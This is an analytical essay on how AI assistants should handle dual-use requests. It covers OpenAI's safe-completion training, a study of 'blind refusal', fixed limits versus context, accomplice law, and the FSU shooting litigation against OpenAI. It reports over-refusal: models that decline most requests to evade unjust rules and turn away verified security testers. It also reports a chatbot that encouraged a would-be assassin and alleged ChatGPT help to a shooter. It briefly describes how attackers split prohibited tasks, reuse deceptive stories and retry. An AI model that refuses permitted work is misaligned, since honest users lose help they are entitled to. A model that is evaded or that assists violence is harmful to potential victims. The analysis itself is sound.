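OpenAI takes a different approach and judges the assistant's answer. Its older models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this training with a question about igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3 gave detailed specifications when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information.

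GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the new method, did not give the specifications even in response to the engineering version of the request. It referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to answer fully, give only general guidance, or refuse and suggest alternatives. In the second, it produces answers and receives a reward for each one:

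reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the general explanation. For illegal activities, an answer counts as unsafe if it would make it materially easier to cause harm. For example, a broad overview of how thieves steal cars is acceptable, but highly actionable instructions are not.

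Intent still matters in one case. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse him even general information that it would give anyone else. This exception is easy to defend because honest people have little reason to claim such a plan, but it doesn't stop a criminal who keeps his plan to himself.

### How safe completions compared with refusals

Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The models also differ in many other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement.

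A better comparison used two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer than the version trained to refuse when prompts were dual-use, and about equally safe when they were benign or malicious. In a separate test on prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent of the other version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30 per cent.

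Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. This mostly reflects the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and gives credit for safety information or suitable alternatives, so a model can score higher by refusing more informatively.

GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

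The researchers classified intent from the prompt alone, so they don't know which senders of dual-use prompts were honest. They therefore can't tell how often a partial answer left honest users without what they needed.

OpenAI has kept the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as the main measure in tests on difficult conversations, and assesses agents on their actions as well as their final answers. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also reports on safe completions. But OpenAI now considers more than the answer, and tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence that reveal harmful intent only when read as a whole.

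Safe completion hasn't removed the trade-off between safety and false refusals. Astra's safety score on the most dangerous biology prompts was 0.998, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for not over-refusing benign biology prompts fell slightly, from 0.989 to 0.978.

Other researchers keep the decision to refuse and change only how the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers, so that its refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives.

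### When both users need the same output

Neither approach can distinguish between repositories A and B if both users need the same script, because the request would score the same in both, and so would the answer. Partial help suits the firework question fairly well, because a professional can get the missing figures from the manufacturer. It is much less useful to the testing firm in A, which needs a working script and already understands password guessing.

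A rule based only on content would have to treat verified defenders and anonymous strangers alike, and OpenAI's results show how much help such a rule can withhold. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept exploits with its standard safeguards, and 92 per cent with the settings for verified users. On authorised-attack exercises, the rate rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent.

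The difficulty of checking some claims doesn't justify ignoring all context. A scope document that the client confirms is far more reliable than the words "authorised test", so supporters of content-based rules can't defend this drawback by arguing that nothing else is reliable.

### Refusing without regard to circumstances

Circumstances can matter even when the user's intent is obvious. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studies requests from people who openly want to break a rule, such as a journalist who wants to get round an authoritarian government's censorship. It defines "blind refusal" as a model declining such a request without regard to whether the rule deserves to be obeyed.

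A language model generated 1,290 requests involving 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and clubs. In the control cases, the rule was fair and properly applied. In the others, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. Automated checks rejected cases where a reasonable person would not immediately see the problem with the rule, or where the method of evasion was a separate reason to refuse.

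The researchers collected answers from 18 model configurations and used another model, GPT-5.4, to classify them. The models gave usable help in 24.6 per cent of the cases with a defective rule and 4.2 per cent of the control cases. So they took some account of circumstances but still declined about three-quarters of the requests that the researchers thought deserved help.

Dangerous knowledge explains only part of this. Where helping required none, the models still declined 59.6 per cent of requests to evade defective rules.

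No model helped often against defective rules and rarely against fair ones. Grok 4 was more permissive, but it helped against 33.5 per cent of the fair rules as well as 58 per cent of the defective ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped against between 7.7 and 10.8 per cent of the defective rules. Pattison and colleagues judged that Claude and Gemini did best.

The models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5 per cent of the cases with a defective rule, and in more than half of the answers that declined to help. Human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 too often counted models as having discussed the rule, so the true shares are probably lower.

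The three-quarters figure includes answers that offered sympathy, legal routes or other alternatives but did not tell the user how to evade the rule. Yuan and colleagues would reward many of these answers as indirectly helpful. Whether these answers are good enough depends on the case. A tenant may be able to use a complaints procedure, but a censored journalist probably can't.

The models also had only the user's word that the rule was unjust, and a landlord might describe the same dispute differently. Some refusals may therefore reflect distrust of the user's account, a possibility the study did not test separately.

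### Letting severity decide how much context counts

Context made more difference when the help required no dangerous knowledge. In those cases, the models helped against defective rules 33.3 percentage points more often than against fair ones, compared with 9.2 points when the help did require such knowledge. A combined rule deliberately adopts this pattern, so context can change the answer a lot when the possible harm is small but very little when it is grave.

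OpenAI built part of such a rule into GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to OpenAI, the model fully answers low-risk dual-use security requests. For high-risk ones, such as those involving complex exploits or large-scale scanning, it gives the most helpful answer it can without the risky details. It should refuse practical help with harmful actions such as stealing passwords from other people's systems.

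OpenAI also adjusts Astra's rule to the user. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model refuses a broader range of risky security requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. Vetted users can get more dual-use help than others, but not the highest-risk kinds.

Under a combined rule, the assistant would explain how to protect a login page in both repositories A and B. It would write the password script in A after checking the scope document, but in B only if the user could explain the customer data and show permission. It would not build a tool to shut down a hospital's computers in either repository.

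Severity and context are hard to separate. OpenAI defines harmful actions partly as "unauthorized" ones on other people's systems, so the same password script could be a harmful action or a dual-use tool, depending on whether the system's owner has agreed. A company that wants severity to limit the role of context has to define the most severe category by what the output can do, without mentioning permission.

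### A limit that no context can lift

The main argument for a fixed limit is that an assistant is unlikely to see evidence strong enough to justify helping with requests that risk the gravest harms. Suppose 1 in 100 requesters is harmful, and helping one of them is a million times as bad as refusing an honest person. The assistant should then help only if its evidence is about 10,000 times as common among honest users as among harmful ones. The credential in the earlier example was only 300 times as common. A fixed limit would lead to the same decision as careful weighing, without the risk that the assistant overestimates the strength of its evidence.

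Judging the request instead of the requester also gives attackers fewer ways around the rule. If a letter from a hospital could get someone access to a dangerous tool, criminals would forge or steal such letters, and they could try many versions until one worked. A rule with no exceptions makes the letter useless to them, although they can still try to disguise the request.

The first argument against a fixed limit is that it also blocks honest people. A hospital's own security team may need to know whether an intruder could shut down its systems, and a criminal with another tool can attack before they find out. Under the rule that Jones and colleagues propose for healthcare systems, the assistant would refuse to help this team.

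A fixed limit also makes classification errors harder to correct. If a filter mistakes a harmless request for a prohibited one, the user can't correct the mistake by explaining or showing evidence, because the rule excludes both. Criminals can still get around the limit by dividing a prohibited job into pieces that each fall below it.

These objections are stronger against broad limits, such as a ban on everything to do with hospitals or malware, than against a short list of outputs that could kill many people or disable essential services. Few honest users need those outputs from a general assistant. A user who disputes the classification should be able to ask the company to review it. The company can also handle the rare honest exceptions outside the assistant, with people who phone the hospital and supervise the test. It can revise the list when it has better evidence, but no user should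 be able to change the list during a conversation.

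## Do standards made for human helpers suit an AI assistant?

A fixed limit on what an assistant will produce can rule out help that no court would punish a person for giving. Such a limit may still be justified, because a shopkeeper may have been wrong to sell a burglar a crowbar even if a court acquits him. An assistant has to decide whether to help, so it can't just adopt a court's standard for when to punish.

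### Punishing a helper and refusing to help

Judges rule on crimes that have already happened and must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An assistant decides before anything has happened, and a mistaken refusal usually wastes someone's afternoon, while a mistaken conviction can put someone in prison for years. That is why the threshold in the earlier examples was about 91 per cent for a murder conviction but 10 per cent for refusing the password script.

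An assistant should also refuse some help that a person could lawfully give. The programmer who knew about the stolen passwords and didn't care is not an accomplice under the Model Penal Code, but an assistant that knew the same thing clearly should not write the script.

The objection is that a defendant gets a hearing, reasons and an appeal, while a refused user may get one sentence and nobody to complain to. Developers could end up restricting lawful work more than any legislature would. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a related worry that automated compliance resembles perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they support, such as traffic rules. These concerns are a good reason to explain refusals and review disputed ones, but not to demand proof beyond reasonable doubt before a refusal.

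Courts also know what happened afterward, and ordinary questions look sinister once the person who asked them has killed somebody. An assistant has to judge the same questions without that knowledge, so a developer shouldn't assume it should have refused every request that came before a crime.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should refuse to act illegally for their users, and that the law should require developers to design them this way, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They doubt that penalties after the event are enough, because investigators may not detect what an agent did or be able to prove that it caused the harm, some companies couldn't pay, and government bodies often have immunity.

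They compare an agent to a knife. After a stabbing we blame the attacker, but if a knife could perceive that its owner was about to commit murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They call such an entity a "legal actor", meaning that it has legal duties but not necessarily any rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether existing law offers any precedent for legal actors of this kind and whether developers can technically make agents follow the law.

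The knife is an easy case because the agent perceives the murder. With a dual-use request, the law may allow an agent to help even when it perceives the crime. An agent that obeyed only the Model Penal Code's purpose rule could write the script for a man who had just announced a break-in, as long as furthering the break-in wasn't its purpose. Following the law clearly isn't enough in this case, and O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their coauthors don't claim that it always is.

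They also think an agent should sometimes be able to do things it predicts may be unlawful. Nobody expects people to obey every law, and legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. A censored journalist who wants to get round a government's filter is a good example.

### One model and millions of users

A model's bad judgement affects far more people than a shopkeeper's. Suppose ten million people ask a model for dual-use help in a month, and 10,000 of them mean harm. If the model helps a tenth of those and refuses 1 per cent of the rest, it assists 1,000 harmful users and turns away about 100,000 honest ones. Both figures are alarming, but they grow in proportion to the number of users, so scale alone doesn't change how likely harmful intent must be before refusing is the better choice.

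A more important difference is that all copies of a model make the same mistakes. A thief who finds a story that fools the model can reuse it in every session and post it online, rather than having to start again as he would with each new shopkeeper. This is a reason for stricter rules where a single successful deception could do enormous harm.

Honest users suffer from shared mistakes too. A tester whom one shopkeeper distrusts can go to another, but if most coding tools run on the same few models, he will meet the same bad rule in many of them. The workshop report also raises the risk of discrimination. A model might learn that men commit more violent crime and refuse a man something it would give a woman. It could do this to far more people than a prejudiced shopkeeper, who can discriminate only against those who enter his shop.

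Having many users mostly protects an AI developer in court, because the developer knows that some of them are criminals but usually not which ones. General knowledge of that kind did not make gun manufacturers liable when Mexico sued them.

### Tailored help

Unlike a shop selling crowbars, which are the same for every buyer, an AI assistant writes the script for a particular website, finds out why it failed and repairs it. In this it is much like the programmer who stayed online to keep her script working.

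Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability and generative AI, compares two American prosecutions in which the kind of help given seems to have mattered. Employees of Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, removed explicit wording from the ads and coached customers on getting past the site's own checks. Two company officers pleaded guilty, and prosecutors won convictions against three others at trial. FedEx allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like any other customer. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

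An assistant looks worse than a shopkeeper on this comparison, but it tailors its help to everybody. Backpage's staff did something for prostitution advertisers that honest advertisers had no use for. A model that repairs a thief's script is closer to FedEx, because it does the same for every programmer. The detail of the help is therefore weak evidence that the developer wanted the crime. It is still a reason for the assistant to be careful, because tailored help can let an incompetent thief do what he otherwise couldn't, unless he could easily get the same help elsewhere.

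An accountant or a lawyer may be a better comparison than a shopkeeper. Participants at the workshop overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that such professionals owe their clients. A loyal adviser starts by trusting the client, which is a reason to help. But some lawyers understand these duties to include obeying the law, and an accountant's loyalty doesn't extend to hiding a client's fraud.

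### Seeing more than a shopkeeper sees

A hardware seller spends two minutes with a stranger, but a coding assistant may have read a user's whole project, so it has less excuse for missing what the project contains. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their colleagues consider a rule under which an AI system "knows" any information that somebody gives it while it is working.

If that rule covered files the assistant opens itself, an assistant that opened the customer list in repository B would be treated as knowing every line of it. This is stricter than the way we treat people, since we don't assume that a clerk who scans a thousand pages knows what each one contains. The rule would be reasonable for a model that reliably notices such details, but harsh for one that overlooks a line in a long file. It could also tempt developers to have the assistant open fewer files, to limit what it is presumed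 to know.

The seller has some evidence that the assistant lacks. He may recognise a regular customer, notice that a stranger is drunk, or ring the firm that supposedly sent the stranger. Because the assistant sees more of the surrounding work, it is fair to expect it to judge the contents of the folder better than the seller could, but not the person who uploaded it.

### Copying and testing

A developer can give a model the same request a thousand times, changing only the user's story, to find out what the model responds to, which a court can't do with a shopkeeper accused of helping a burglar. The developer can also correct a fault without proving that anyone is guilty. The rules that protect defendants have little purpose here, because retraining a model doesn't imprison anybody. This favours holding the assistant to a higher standard than a person.

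The workshop participants discussed whether the law's usual standard, the reasonable person, is too low for AI. Under one proposal, an AI system behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and artificial, who do the same kind of thing. The comparison rate is unknown for dual-use help, since nobody records, for example, how often shopkeepers sell tools to burglars. The measure also doesn't count false refusals, so a model that refused every request would meet it.

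Criminals can also run experiments on a model. A shopkeeper will remember a man he has turned away five times, but a model may have no memory of earlier attempts. Good test results may therefore overstate how well a model resists someone who keeps trying.

### Whose state of mind counts

Suppose a software company builds an AI developer's model into its coding tool. A thief tells the tool he is planning a break-in, and the tool writes his script. The plan is in the conversation, but no employee of either company has read it.

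On the orthodox view, an AI model can't be an accomplice. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains that the law treats AI as software or property, with no legal personality, no capacity to act and no mind that could be guilty. He discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion that he meant to kill the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, where he was carrying a crossbow. The sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime, but did not decide whether the AI was culpable. Krook thinks a person who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. That person would also have had to intend to encourage the crime, and a chatbot's intent is in doubt.

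O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's group think courts could infer an AI agent's intent. Jurors already infer human intent from circumstances, and with an AI agent they could consider its instructions, the information it had, its written reasoning and perhaps scientific studies of its internal workings. If an agent repeatedly presses a vulnerable person to transfer money, it is hard to describe its behavior without saying it intended to get the money. The group cautions that written reasoning may not reveal how a model reached its answer, so the absence of guilty intent in that reasoning doesn't establish innocence.

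They also suggest leaving out the state of mind. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain property can't commit fraud, whatever it believes. This works for fraud because the false statement is objectionable in itself. It works badly for rules against helping with crime, because writing the password script is the same act in repositories A and B, and only the helper's state of mind distinguishes the two cases.

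Another of their suggestions is more useful here. A court could ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. That test is closer to negligence than to anything accomplice law requires, so it would be a harsh basis for sending a person to prison. It is much more suitable as a starting point for an assistant deciding whether to help, although the assistant should refuse when the possible harm is grave, even if it is unlikely.

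If the model can't be guilty, prosecutors have to consider the companies instead. *Artificial Guilt?* concludes that a company risks liability as an accomplice if it purposefully assists crime, for example by configuring a model to bypass safety filters, but that knowing about the crime or being indifferent to it is generally not enough. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the US Justice Department's criminal division, took a similar view of people who develop "neutral tools" without criminal intent, though he was speaking about digital assets.

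A developer's written instructions can be unusually good evidence of what the developer wanted. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology site, describes a Chinese prosecution over obscene chatbot conversations. The developers had written in the system prompt that explicit sexual content was allowed, and court documents treated this as revealing clear intent. The defence disputes the case against them.

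Prosecutors could also accuse a company of recklessness in its own conduct, but Just Security's examples suggest that such cases are difficult. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people. Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber after its self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and charged the distracted backup driver instead. A California jury did convict Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour, but there had been repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents before the attack. A developer would probably be most at risk if it had ignored equally specific warnings about its model.

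The software company in the example may be able to read the conversation, so it is better placed than a distant manufacturer to learn about one user. But being able to read a log doesn't mean the company knows what is in it. Prosecutors might argue that the company knew whatever its model "knew". Since 1909, American corporations have been liable for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their work and partly for the company's benefit, and Just Security expects similar liability for AI agents to become more likely. A Canadian tribunal has already held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong information about fares, but that was a civil negligence claim, which didn't require proof of a guilty mind.

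The thief who asked for the help may therefore be the only one responsible for it. Krook would narrow this gap partly by making developers strictly liable for certain public harms, so that nobody would have to prove fault. Another proposal from the workshop would require less care from the developer when the model behaved more reasonably.

An assistant can decide whether to help before any of this is settled. At that point, only the information it has matters, because nothing else can change its answer.

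### Allegations over the Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. A year later James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Uthmeier said that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus. Central Florida Public Media (2026) reports that Ikner's last question was about the shotgun's safety mechanism. Uthmeier has since added the killing of two University of South Florida students to the investigation, because the man accused of it had also asked ChatGPT questions.

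According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*, Uthmeier argues that a person who had given ChatGPT's answers would face a murder charge, because Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal in the first degree. He admits that applying this to a language model is "uncharted territory".

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, is suing OpenAI in federal court on claims including negligence, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Reese Gourley, who survived, filed a federal suit in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The state brought a civil case on 1 June, which Rinkerman (2026) describes as the first by any state against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In September, Uthmeier asked the judge to stop OpenAI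 developing new models until it had added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but denied responsibility, according to Fortune (2026). In court it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, and that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has asked the federal court to dismiss three suits. OpenAI also argues that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Joshi answers that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow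 Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Brown (2026) defends OpenAI in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, arguing that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in answer to questions that were not obviously murderous. That may be true of each question separately. Many people ask about ammunition, and many ask when a campus is busy. Far fewer ask about both, so the combination is stronger evidence of violent intent than either question alone, especially if the two come close together. The strength of that evidence in Ikner's case depends on what else he wrote and in what order.

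Uthmeier's comparison with a person depends on the same facts. A gun-shop clerk who answered these questions without suspecting anything would not be an accomplice to murder, but one who understood the plan and kept advising might well be. The comparison doesn't show which clerk ChatGPT resembled. Even if it resembled the second, prosecutors would have to connect that understanding to the company. A lawyer writing in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, applies *Lauria* and concludes that even substantial help is not enough without a shared criminal purpose.

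### Where the cases stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's requests to dismiss the suits or on the state's request to halt development. The criminal investigation doesn't appear to have led to a charge either, so the claims about what ChatGPT did remain allegations.

The outcome of the civil suits may have little to do with intent. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product, and predicts that the negligence claims will depend on whether the chatbot caused the harm.

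In a different case, a court allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted another company's wrongdoing by supplying cloud infrastructure for its AI application, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. The ruling suggests that such claims can at least get past the first stage, but the court did not decide whether Google had done anything wrong.

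### The proposed penalties for companies

On 8 September 2026 Florida Attorney General Uthmeier proposed a new law on chatbots' role in crimes, which would be unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such cases. The proposal includes heavy fines, payments to victims and supervision of the company by an outside monitor, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. It was still a proposal in December.

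News reports differ about what would trigger the proposed penalties. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026) refers to companies whose products people use "to facilitate crimes", while Espy's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) refers to chatbots that "engage in crimes". If use in a crime were enough, a company could be punished for providing a map or translation that nobody would think of refusing, so it would have a strong reason to refuse anything doubtful. If the chatbot itself had to take part, legislators would need to define what taking part means for something that may have no intentions.

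A narrower law could punish a company that knew, from its own tests or from specific warnings, that its model was helping people who had revealed violent plans, and took no reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would have to prove what people at the company knew and did, which courts already know how to judge.
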